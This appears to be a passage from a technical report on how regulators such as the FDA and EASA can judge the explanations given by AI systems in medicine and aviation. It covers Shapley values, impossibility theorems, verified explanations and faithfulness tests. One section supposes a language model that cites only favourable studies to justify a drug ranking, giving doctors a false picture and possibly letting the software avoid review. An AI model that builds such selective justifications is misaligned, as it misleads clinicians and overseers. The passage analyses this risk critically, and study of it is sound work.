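The draft also describes precision studies, which measure how much a device's output varies when someone repeats a measurement on the same patient. Repeated X-rays would expose patients to unnecessary radiation, so a company could instead slightly rotate or brighten the same image. The FDA recommends these studies for the device's output, but they would suit heat maps too. If a slight rotation changes the probability only from 0.81 to 0.80 but moves the highlighted area from the left lung to the right, the radiologist has no reason to rely on the map.

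Some of the FDA's evidence for transparency concerns people's attitudes. The draft reports that including suitable information has more than doubled willingness to use a device, and that a model card (a short summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits) can increase users' trust and understanding. But willingness to use a device is weak evidence of safety, because the map that always highlights the lung might also make people more willing to use a device.

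EASA requires a learned model to be frozen at approval, but the FDA can authorise specified changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, so the company can make them without a new submission. If the company retrains the network under such a plan, the old tests of the heat map may no longer apply, even if accuracy has improved. A careful plan would require the company to repeat those tests after every update.

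### When decision support is not a medical device

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets the part of the exclusion that covers software for clinical decisions. The FDA first finalised this guidance in September 2022, revised it on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out the four criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

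1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is meant to let the professional review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

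The X-ray software fails Criterion 1 no matter how good its heat map is. Explanations can therefore change the legal status of software only if it meets the other criteria. Such software mostly works from medical records, guidelines and published studies.

For Criterion 4, FDA recommends that a company state the software's purpose, intended users and patients, list its inputs, and explain why they are relevant. The company should describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should include patient-specific information and show anything missing or unexpected in the inputs. A company may take another approach if it achieves the same result.

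Only the last of these recommendations concerns a particular patient. A company could follow the others by providing a manual. The FDA expects the background information even if the software is complex or proprietary, so a company cannot meet Criterion 4 if it withholds that information as a trade secret. The FDA also warns against overloading the reader. The most useful information should come first, with more detail available for those who want it.

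Software that applies published rules can easily show a doctor the basis for its recommendations. In one of the FDA's examples, the software lists treatments for patients with kidney failure. It identifies the practice guidelines it follows, describes how the patient's details match their criteria, and shows whether any expected information was missing from the record. If the software works only by matching patients to the guidelines, this explanation shows the doctor how it actually produced the list.

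### Two lists of treatments

Two other examples in the guidance are almost identical. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient, and the other ranks authorised treatments for a patient with depression. Both use the patient's diagnosis and demographic details to analyse outcomes in a database of clinical studies. Neither is for urgent decisions, and both identify the information they take from the patient's record. FDA considers the cancer program to be outside device regulation but the depression program to be a device.

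The two programs differ in what they give the doctor. The cancer program identifies the full reports of the studies and summarises the strength of each. It gives the basis for the ranking, shows which studies most closely match the patient, and includes the warnings from each drug's label. The depression program does not provide the full reports, identify the closest studies or show the warnings.

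Suppose the cancer program ranks drug A above drug B for a patient aged 78. It displays the closest study, of 400 patients, in which tumours shrank in 60 per cent of those on A and 45 per cent of those on B. The doctor opens the study's report and finds that nobody in it was older than 70. A's label also lists kidney damage as a risk, and this patient's kidneys are already weak. The doctor can reasonably choose B without knowing anything about the program's code.

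A doctor using the depression program sees only that it ranked treatment C above treatment D. The doctor could search the literature, but would not know which studies the ranking was based on or whether the patients in those studies resembled the doctor's own patient.

The FDA says readers can assume its examples meet any criterion it does not mention. On that assumption, the company could take the depression program out of device regulation by adding the missing information, without changing the ranking or the algorithm.

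The outcome would probably differ in the European Union. EU medical device law normally puts software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, which requires an independent assessment. MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance from the EU's medical device and AI authorities, explains that AI in a device needing such an assessment is high-risk under the AI Act. A cancer program that used AI could therefore, with the same display, be free of device regulation in the United States and high-risk in the EU.

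### Whether the basis has to be the real one

In a third example in the guidance, a company describes its program's training data but not the reasons for the program's recommendations. The program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The labelling covers its purpose, users and outputs. FDA still classes it as a device, partly because doctors cannot tell which information it takes from the record or whether the results apply to their own patients. They also have no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

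The word "influenced" suggests that the FDA wants the rationale. The FDA's cancer example also refers to the basis of the ranking and the studies the program relies on. On this reading, a program that ranks drugs with one method and then searches for studies to support the ranking does not meet Criterion 4.

One can argue for a looser reading, as with EASA's validity objective. Real studies that support drug A help doctors use their own judgement, whatever produced the ranking, and doctors can see if the studies are weak.

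But a justification can mislead if it cites only favorable evidence. Suppose a network ranks drug A first because the hospitals in its training data usually prescribed it, and a language model then finds three real studies in which A did well but doesn't search for the two in which it did badly. A doctor who reviews the three studies carefully will still get a false impression of how well A works. The FDA's advice that inputs should not omit material information helps only if the company applies it to the evidence shown to the doctor as well as to the ranking.

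The Criterion 4 recommendations do not include a test of whether the stated basis produced the recommendation. The FDA recommends studies that validate the algorithm or its recommendations, but these could show that the ranking is good even if the reasons given for it are wrong. The FDA adds that some developers may need usability tests of whether professionals can review the basis independently. Doctors in such a test might understand the three studies perfectly even if those studies did not produce the recommendation.

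The exclusion makes this gap more serious. A company can sell software that is not a device without FDA clearance, and it normally judges for itself whether its software meets the criteria. A convincing but false explanation could therefore help software avoid the review in which an assessor might have found that the explanation was false. For a device, the FDA's draft at least recommends validating explanation tools.

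The criterion also depends on whether software is meant to enable independent review, although patients are affected by whether doctors actually do the review. A busy doctor might accept the top-ranked drug 49 times out of 50 without opening a study. A better usability test would include some flawed rankings, for example five among 20 cases, each based on a study of the wrong stage of cancer. If most doctors approved them, the display would not be enabling independent review in practice, even if it contained everything on the FDA's list.

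### Urgent decisions

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also cites automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because the system did not prompt them. It reasons that this bias increases when people have to act quickly.

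Faruq and Deoras give several pairs of programs that differ mainly in urgency:

| Less urgent version | Urgent version, which fails Criterion 4 |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends a course of care for acute back pain after an injury |
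| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate treatment |

The less urgent versions do not strictly qualify for the exclusion either. Each gives a single result instead of a list of options, so it fails Criterion 3. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, a policy that does not extend to the urgent versions.

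The 2022 guidance placed the limit on urgent decisions under Criterion 3. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), moving it to Criterion 4 left the FDA's overall approach unchanged, and the agency still has not said when a decision is time-critical. In its examples, the FDA treats a prediction for the next 24 hours as time-critical, but not a prediction for 90 days. A company whose software predicts heart attacks over the next week cannot tell from these examples whether the limit applies.

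The 24-hour example also shows that reading time cannot be the only consideration. A doctor could read two studies in an hour and still have most of the day left to act. The FDA's argument about automation bias supports the limit better, since a warning of a heart attack tomorrow pressures the doctor to act before checking it.

EASA also sees no use for real-time explanations in time-critical situations, but concludes only that the system need not provide them then. The FDA concludes that the software should stay under regulation, because the doctor cannot act as an independent check. The two positions are compatible, because if users have no time to assess an explanation, someone has to assess the system beforehand.

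In the EU, a patient with chest pain who is rated by triage software may have a right to an explanation of the decision afterwards. In the United States, the same software would probably be a medical device whatever explanation it gave the nurse, because US guidance treats programs that detect sepsis or direct stroke patients to a specialist centre as time-critical.

### Generative AI

Generative AI makes explanations easy to produce, so displaying reasons is weaker evidence that anyone can review the real basis of a recommendation. Covington says the revised guidance on decision support does not address AI, although the FDA mentions machine learning as one approach that a company might have to summarise.

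In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposed approach as "competency-based". Taylor reports that the FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal year 2027.

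A competence test could show that a device usually recommends the right treatment. To show that the device's stated reasons actually affected its recommendation, examiners would also have to change the facts it cited, such as a penicillin allergy, and check whether the recommendation changed.

The FDA's three main documents differ in what they ask companies to provide and test:

| | Transparency principles (2024) | Draft on AI-enabled devices (2025) | Guidance on decision support (2026) |
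|---|---|---|---|
| **Main definition** | Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain a device's logic understandably | Transparency means communicating information that people can understand and act on | Professionals can independently review the basis of a recommendation |
| **Audience** | Users, patients, administrators and payers | Everyone who uses, buys or maintains the device | Health professionals |
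| **Documents** | None required, but sharing the logic is good practice when it is available | Device description, user interface, labelling and risk management file | Purpose, inputs, development, validation and patient-specific information |
| **Test of the capability** | None specified | Checks that users receive and understand key information | Usability testing in some cases |
| **Test of the explanation** | None specified | "Appropriate testing" of explainability tools | None specified for whether the stated basis is the real one |

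## What argument and proof show about the limits of explanations

EASA and the FDA both want explanations to be valid, but neither specifies how closely an explanation must match the calculation behind an output. Researchers disagree about how close a match is possible and whether safety depends on it. Some would replace opaque models with ones that people can read. Others care more about evidence that a model performs well than about how it works. Still others treat explanations as useful but partial evidence. Mathematical results published since 2022 have settled some of these questions for particular methods.

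### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If it reproduced everything the model computes, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and users who cannot tell which cases it gets wrong have little reason to trust the explanation.

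A simple model that closely matches a system's outputs can still mislead people about how the system works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, software that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. An engineer who approximated a diversion assistant's network could similarly attribute an airport's ranking to its country when the ranking came from its runway length.

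Rudin recommends models that people can follow directly and rejects the common belief that they are usually less accurate. When inputs have a natural meaning, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the results, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about it. Three rules based on age and past crimes predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

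Rudin's argument for readable models suits certification because an assessor can trace such a model much as they would conventional code. A diversion assistant's inputs are mostly quantities with names and units, so an applicant who chooses a neural network should have to show what the extra complexity achieves. Camera images are a harder case. Rudin accepts that deep learning performs much better on them, though designers can still make some parts of these models interpretable.

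However, the argument only rules out an explanation that could stand in for the whole model. "With eight knots less crosswind, airport B would have ranked first" leaves out nearly everything the network does, but an engineer can confirm it by running the network. Rudin objects that explanations like this omit too much. In one example, the heat map for classifying a picture as a Siberian husky is almost the same as the one for classifying it as a transverse flute. The maps show which parts of the picture the network used, but not how it used them. A short explanation can therefore be true but incomplete, and an assessor needs to know which question it answers.

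### The case for validated performance

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors do not have to know how a treatment works to use it. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that these drugs worked justified their use, and London would judge medical AI by the same standard. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called it a "false hope" that current methods could explain decisions about individual patients. They recommended rigorous validation instead, including on data from outside the setting where the model was developed.

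Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that scientific researchers who draw conclusions from data always risk being wrong, even without AI, so requiring full transparency before trusting an AI system may be unusually demanding.

Aviation regulators already expect companies to trace conventional software from requirements to code, so the demand for explainability is not unusual there. But examiners license pilots based on training and tests, without being able to inspect how they think. The disagreement is partly about whether to treat a neural network like software or like a pilot. The comparison with pilots is imperfect because examiners know how people usually fail, whereas a network can fail on an image that no person would find difficult. A network therefore needs much broader tests.

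Validation works best when the outcome happens often enough to count. As with sampled explanations, rarer failures take proportionally more trials to rule out. Supporting a claim of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flights would take about three billion flights with no such failure. For such claims, an applicant needs some other protection, such as conventional code that limits what the network can do.

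The test data must also contain the cases that reveal a fault. The X-ray network that looks for chest drains would do well on data from any hospital where most patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain. London and Ghassemi's group would presumably want a test on untreated patients, which would expose the fault, but someone has to think of collecting those X-rays.

### Explanations as partial evidence

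A heat map that highlights the drain gives the company a reason to run that test. If the network then misses untreated patients, the test has confirmed the fault, whether or not the heat map was accurate. The company still needs to run the test if the map highlights the lung, because the map may be wrong.

This use of explanations fits a safety case, in which each claim has its own evidence. It is also compatible with much of the other two positions, since an applicant can use a readable model where one performs well enough, validate the whole system, and use explanations to decide what else to test. But if the applicant offers an explanation as the only evidence for a claim, the assessor has to know what that kind of explanation can establish. For feature attribution, part of the answer comes from mathematics.

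### A minimal sufficient reason

A minimal sufficient reason is a smallest set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. "Smallest" means that removing any value from the set would destroy the guarantee, so one output can have several such sets of different sizes. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call these sets abductive explanations. For a model f and a case v, a set S of inputs is sufficient if

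f(x) = f(v) for every possible input x that has the same values as v on S.

An input is relevant to the output if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and otherwise irrelevant.

For example, an assistant might accept an airport if its runway is long enough (x₁) and either the forecast is clear (x₂) or the airport has an instrument landing system (x₃). Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the rule is

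f = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃).

The assistant accepts an airport with a long runway, a clear forecast and no landing system, which is the case (1, 1, 0). The long runway and clear forecast guarantee this result whether or not the airport has a landing system. No other pair does, because the assistant could reject an airport with no landing system if only the forecast were bad or only the runway were short. The only minimal sufficient reason is therefore {x₁, x₂}, and x₃ is irrelevant.

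### Shapley values for the same airport

The Shapley values for this airport depend on the assistant's average output when only some inputs are known. If the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the averages are:

| Known inputs | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| x₁ = 1 | 3/4 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1/2 |
| x₃ = 0 | 1/4 |
| x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0 | 1/2 |
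| x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 |

The first average is 3/8 because the assistant accepts three of the eight possible airports. With three inputs, the Shapley formula gives an input's effect a weight of 1/3 when it comes first or last, and 1/6 when it comes after one particular other input:

φ₁ = 1/3 (3/4 − 3/8) + 1/6 (1 − 1/2) + 1/6 (1/2 − 1/4) + 1/3 (1 − 1/2) = 5/12

φ₂ = 1/3 (1/2 − 3/8) + 1/6 (1 − 3/4) + 1/6 (1/2 − 1/4) + 1/3 (1 − 1/2) = 7/24

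φ₃ = 1/3 (1/4 − 3/8) + 1/6 (1/2 − 3/4) + 1/6 (1/2 − 1/2) + 1/3 (1 − 1) = −1/12

The values sum to 5/8, the difference between this airport's output of 1 and the average output of 3/8. The missing landing system gets −1/12, although it does not affect the output once the runway and forecast are known.

Shapley values commonly give irrelevant inputs scores other than zero, which Huang and Marques-Silva consider misleading. *Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) reports that this happens to at least one irrelevant input in more than 99 per cent of yes-or-no functions with four inputs. An irrelevant input can even outrank a relevant one, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that this can happen with any number of yes-or-no inputs. It also happens in models that other researchers built. *Refutation of Shapley Values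 for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) reports it in 151 of the 768 possible cases for a published decision tree that classifies patients by signs such as neck stiffness and seizures.

One of their examples is a decision tree that predicts how many activities a student will join. It predicts one activity for every honours student. Yet for an honours student who lives in a city and studies science, honours status has a Shapley value of 0, while living in a city gets 1/12 and studying science gets −1/2. If the tree's predictions change only for arts students without honours, honours status ranks first for the science student, even though that student's prediction stays the same.

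These are exact values, but the popular software tool SHAP usually estimates them, which adds another source of error. Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's ranking of the inputs with the exact ranking in 3,200 cases from six small models and found that the two fully matched in only 113.

### Whether Shapley values answer a different question

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they were never meant to identify sufficient reasons. Someone who learns only that an airport has no landing system should lower their estimate of its chance of acceptance from 3/8 to 1/4. If they already know that the runway is long, learning this should lower their estimate from 3/4 to 1/2. The score of −1/12 averages such changes, so it correctly measures what the missing system contributes on average.

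Huang and Marques-Silva respond that people use the scores to find out what mattered in a particular case. They also show that the smallest set of changes that would alter an output never includes an irrelevant input. Either a shorter runway or a worse forecast would get this airport rejected, while adding a landing system would have no effect. A pilot who saw −1/12 beside the missing system might reasonably but wrongly think its absence had nearly ruled the airport out.

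Both sides are right about the question they have in mind, so an applicant who submits Shapley values should state which question they answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the Shapley calculation. The interventional version measures how the output would change if someone forced an input to a baseline value, while the conditional version measures how observing the input changes the expected output. The two agree in general only when the inputs are independent, as they are in the airport example. In real weather, fog and low wind often occur together, so the conditional version could credit wind speed in a network that uses only visibility.

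A certifier may want to know whether a network ignores an airport's name. If the name's exact interventional score is not zero, the name affects the output for some inputs. If the score is zero, the network may still depend on the name, as the honours student's case shows.

Researchers could also change how the scores are calculated. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the misleading scores to the function that supplies the averages, not to Shapley's method of dividing credit, and proposes corrected scores. One possible correction gives a set of inputs the value 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it does not. In the airport example, the runway and forecast then get 1/2 each and the landing system gets 0. This correction requires establishing which sets guarantee the output, which can be very hard for a large model. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews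 evidence of misleading scores beyond yes-or-no functions, in models that predict quantities and in models whose output varies smoothly.

### An impossibility theorem for feature attribution

The honours student's scores changed because the tree treated other students differently. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about this kind of dependence for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a chosen baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

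The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model would behave if one input changed slightly from its current value. It makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple straight-line behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size normally are.

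The user has to decide between two possible behaviours, for example whether the output rises or falls as the input increases. Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting one of these behaviours when the model has it. Specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly ruling it out when the model has the other. For any decision rule that uses only the attribution, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

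Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so in the worst case no such rule can do better than guessing.

For example, suppose a network scores an airport only by its crosswind. The current wind is 10 knots and the score is 60. The baseline is a single flight with a 30-knot wind and a score of 40, so a complete method must attribute 60 − 40 = 20 points to the wind. In one such network, the score falls steadily from 60 to 40 as the wind rises from 10 to 30 knots. In another, it first rises to 65 at 15 knots and then falls to 40. The wind's attribution is the same in both networks, although a small increase in wind would lower the score in the first and raise it in the second.

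The result covers the worst case over all models in the class, and engineers usually know more about their own network than which class it belongs to, so it does not prove that every SHAP score is uninformative. But Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the sign of the attribution can mislead at least a quarter of the time on average, even for a family of very simple curves. When they trained networks on eight standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test.

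Attributions are still correct for a linear model, and the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes at a given point, is still reliable for a sufficiently small change in an input. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) argues that guarantees tend to hold only in simple settings like these, where people have less need of an explanation.

The most useful option for certification is to run the model repeatedly. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε when an input rises by up to δ, then n random trials detect it with a probability of at least

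1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a probability of about 92 per cent. The cost rises steeply when several inputs can change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 trials. That is often affordable on a computer, but an image with thousands of pixels would be out of reach.

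An applicant who wants to show that the airport's name has no effect should therefore change the name and rerun the network instead of submitting a table of SHAP scores. The applicant has to state the question precisely to run this test, but doesn't need an explanation method.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly correlated, where "complete" means that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. Retraining can produce an equally accurate network that relies on a different member of a correlated pair, such as visibility instead of cloud height. A ranking faithful to each network would then change after retraining, while one that stayed the same would be wrong about at least one of them. The ranking could instead give up completeness and leave the pair tied. An assessor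 who sees two correlated factors change order after an update should not assume that the network has become less safe or that the explanation method has broken.

### Proving an explanation for an image

Formal verification can prove that some explanations of a neural network are correct. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a stated region, whereas a test checks only a sample. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses a verifier to find sets of pixels that are sufficient to determine a network's output, as long as the other pixels change only by a limited amount.

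Their definition adds two numbers, ε and δ, to the idea of a minimal sufficient reason. A set of pixels is a sufficient explanation if the output changes by at most δ whenever those pixels keep their values and every other pixel changes by at most ε.

VeriX starts with no pixels in the explanation and tests them one at a time, usually beginning with those that seem to affect the output least. For each pixel, it uses the verifier to check whether the output could change by more than δ if this pixel and all those already set aside varied together. If the verifier proves that it could not, VeriX sets the pixel aside as irrelevant. Otherwise, VeriX adds it to the explanation. If the verifier finds an image that changes the output by more than δ, that image also serves as a counterfactual.

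Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to a network that helps an aircraft stay on a taxiway. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using pictures from a camera on the right wing, which are cropped to the taxiway and reduced to 27 by 54 grey pixels. In one picture, the true distance was 3.94 metres and the estimate was 3.91. With ε at 5 per cent, the explanations mostly contained pixels along the centreline and a more distant line. They also included part of the empty taxiway at the bottom of the picture, apparently because the estimate also depends on the centreline not being there.

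This partly answers Rudin, because the explanation is much simpler than the network yet provably true of it. Unlike a heat map, the explanation also gives a guarantee that could support a specific safety claim. If the grass beside the taxiway is entirely outside the explanation, an assessor knows that changes of up to 5 per cent in the grass cannot move the estimate by more than δ while the pixels in the explanation stay the same.

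The guarantee is narrow, however. The proof assumes that the pixels in the explanation stay fixed. A cloud would darken those pixels too, although Wu and colleagues suggest that a 5 per cent range could cover modest changes in brightness caused by weather. The proof also applies to only one picture at a time, and it can be correct even when the network's estimate is wrong. Changing the order of pixels or the value of ε can change the explanation. For one handwritten digit, varying every pixel by 1 per cent could not change the network's answer, so the explanation needed no pixels. An applicant should fix ε and δ in advance, based on conditions the aircraft will meet, and treat the result as evidence for engineers, since a pilot could do little with a list of pixels.

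### How large a network the proofs can cover

The time VeriX needs depends heavily on the network. With pixels allowed to vary by 3 per cent, it took about two minutes per taxiway picture on a small, simple network and almost two and a half hours on a convolutional network, a type designed for images. A faster but less exact verifier let Wu and colleagues apply VeriX to a road-sign network with about 106,000 ReLUs, which are simple switching units. The explanations were still provably sufficient, but some contained more pixels than necessary because VeriX keeps a pixel whenever the verifier's result is inconclusive.

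Later work has reduced the computation required. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first looks for an explanation in a smaller, simplified version of the network and adds detail only where the proof needs it. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reuses work from earlier checks and handles image networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons. For networks with tens of millions of parameters, it still takes about an hour per image.

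Those large networks had been trained to make verification easier. The method also focuses on feedforward ReLU networks, and according to the paper, other architectures will need better verifiers first. An applicant who wants this kind of proof has to plan for it when choosing and training the network, since it may be impossible to obtain for a finished one.

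## Technical tests of whether explanations are faithful

Proofs like VeriX's cover only some networks, so most applicants would have to test their explanations instead. A review cited in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) counted more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations, in 41 families.

### The Co-12 properties

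Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 361 papers in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* and sorted the tests by what they measure. Their scheme has twelve properties of a good explanation, known as the Co-12 because every name begins with "Co". Six concern an explanation's content, three its presentation (such as compactness) and three its user. The main technical tests measure five of them:

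| Test | Main property | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or insert inputs | Correctness and completeness | Do the inputs said to matter change the output, and do they account for all of it? |
| Randomise the weights | Correctness | Does the explanation depend on what the network learned? |
| Train on shuffled labels | Contrastivity | Does the explanation change when the task does? |
| Compare with a known answer | Correctness | Does the explanation give the true reasons? |
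| Change the input slightly | Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? |
| Compare several methods | Coherence | Does the explanation fit what other sources suggest? |

Correctness is another name for faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues warn against confusing it with coherence, or plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits what people already believe. Of the 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method, 58 per cent reported a quantitative test, and a third offered only examples that looked reasonable. Papers that measured only one property often measured coherence.

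Faithfulness alone is not enough either. A table of 16 exact figures could be correct and still be useless to a pilot with smoke in the cabin. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which adapts the Co-12 to explanations of a model's uncertainty, also advises against using faithfulness as the only criterion.

### Deleting and inserting inputs

Suppose a neural network with 16 inputs gives airport A a score of 76, and the display attributes this mainly to weather, medical care and runway length, in that order. In a single-deletion test, an engineer replaces one input with a neutral value, such as its average over past flights, and runs the network again. The engineer repeats this for each input, then checks whether the inputs with the highest stated importance changed the score the most.

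An incremental test removes the inputs cumulatively, starting with the most important. The score should fall faster than when the engineer removes them in random order. An insertion test starts from neutral values and restores the real ones.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when the inputs ranked highest by the explanation are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those inputs are kept. If a score of 76 falls to 58 without the top three inputs and to 74 with only those three, comprehensiveness is 18 and sufficiency is 2. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency value.

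The main weakness of deletion tests is that they can create inputs unlike anything in the training data. If an engineer blacks out part of an X-ray, the network's output may change because the picture is strange, even if the network had not relied on that part. Nauta and colleagues describe several remedies. Engineers can retrain the network without the deleted inputs, but this tests a different network. They can also fill the gap with realistic values, but the outline of the deleted area may still reveal the answer.

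Deletion can also miss inputs that duplicate each other. If cloud height and visibility carry nearly the same information, removing either one may barely change the score, even though the network uses both. Removing both at once would reveal this, but an engineer has to think of testing them together.

Some explanation methods are guaranteed to pass certain tests. For example, one metric checks only that the attributions add up to the right total. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are designed to meet that condition, so a good score is not evidence that they divided the total correctly among the inputs.

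A related measure, fidelity, is the agreement between a network's outputs and those of a simpler model that stands in for it. Like behavioural accuracy in the draft of TS 6254, fidelity cannot show that the two models reach their outputs for the same reasons, so Nauta and colleagues classify it as a measure of completeness. They cite a proof that, for any classifier, it is possible to build another with the same outputs on all the original data but arbitrarily different heat maps.

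Engineers can also test explanations by intervening inside a network. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of artificially altering those features. In the simpler of two set-ups, SHAP's importance scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects. Its correlation with their direction was −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The attributions therefore gave a weak indication of which features mattered and none of which way they pushed the output, much as one would expect from the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

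### Randomising the network

A heat map can look convincing just because it outlines the object in the picture. An edge detector, which finds outlines without any access to the network, produces similar images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison and proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the network at all.

In the first test, the researchers made a heat map for a trained network, then replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. After each layer, they made a new map and measured its similarity to the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. The networks included Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

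Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Grad-CAM shows the areas that most affect the output through the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer resembled the original, a change that someone who only looked at the maps could have missed.

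For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a digit, where a person would expect it to.

These tests examine the explanation method, so a failure counts against every map the method makes for that network. Suppose a company used Guided Backpropagation to show that its taxiway camera network relies on the centreline. If the maps barely changed when the network's weights were randomised, an assessor could reject all of them without studying individual maps. A pass is much weaker evidence that the maps are faithful. Nauta and colleagues call sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient, since a map can change with the weights and be wrong both before and after.

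A method that fails these tests on some images may pass them on others. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted the right object and produced a visibly different map for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the results depend on how the experimenter randomises the weights. An applicant should therefore run the tests on its own network and images rather than rely on published results.

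Researchers still use these checks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied them to networks that both locate and name objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the layer-by-layer version on a newer type of image network, and the network's maps changed substantially.

### Comparing explanations with a known answer

The most direct test is to apply an explanation method to a model when the tester already knows how it produces its outputs. This can be a readable model, such as the diversion assistant's weighted formula, treated as though it were opaque. If the method ranks closeness as the largest contributor to a ranking, but the formula shows it was weather, the method's explanation is wrong.

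*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested existing faithfulness metrics on perfect explanations taken from a decision tree, a readable model, in two experiments on datasets of 52,000 images. Every metric wrongly indicated a lack of faithfulness, and the best was 30 per cent away from the score a perfect explanation should get. The paper concluded that the metrics were not reliable enough for real use. The metrics may behave differently on neural networks, because a decision tree's output changes in jumps, but an applicant who submits a score should first show that the metric scores a correct explanation accurately.

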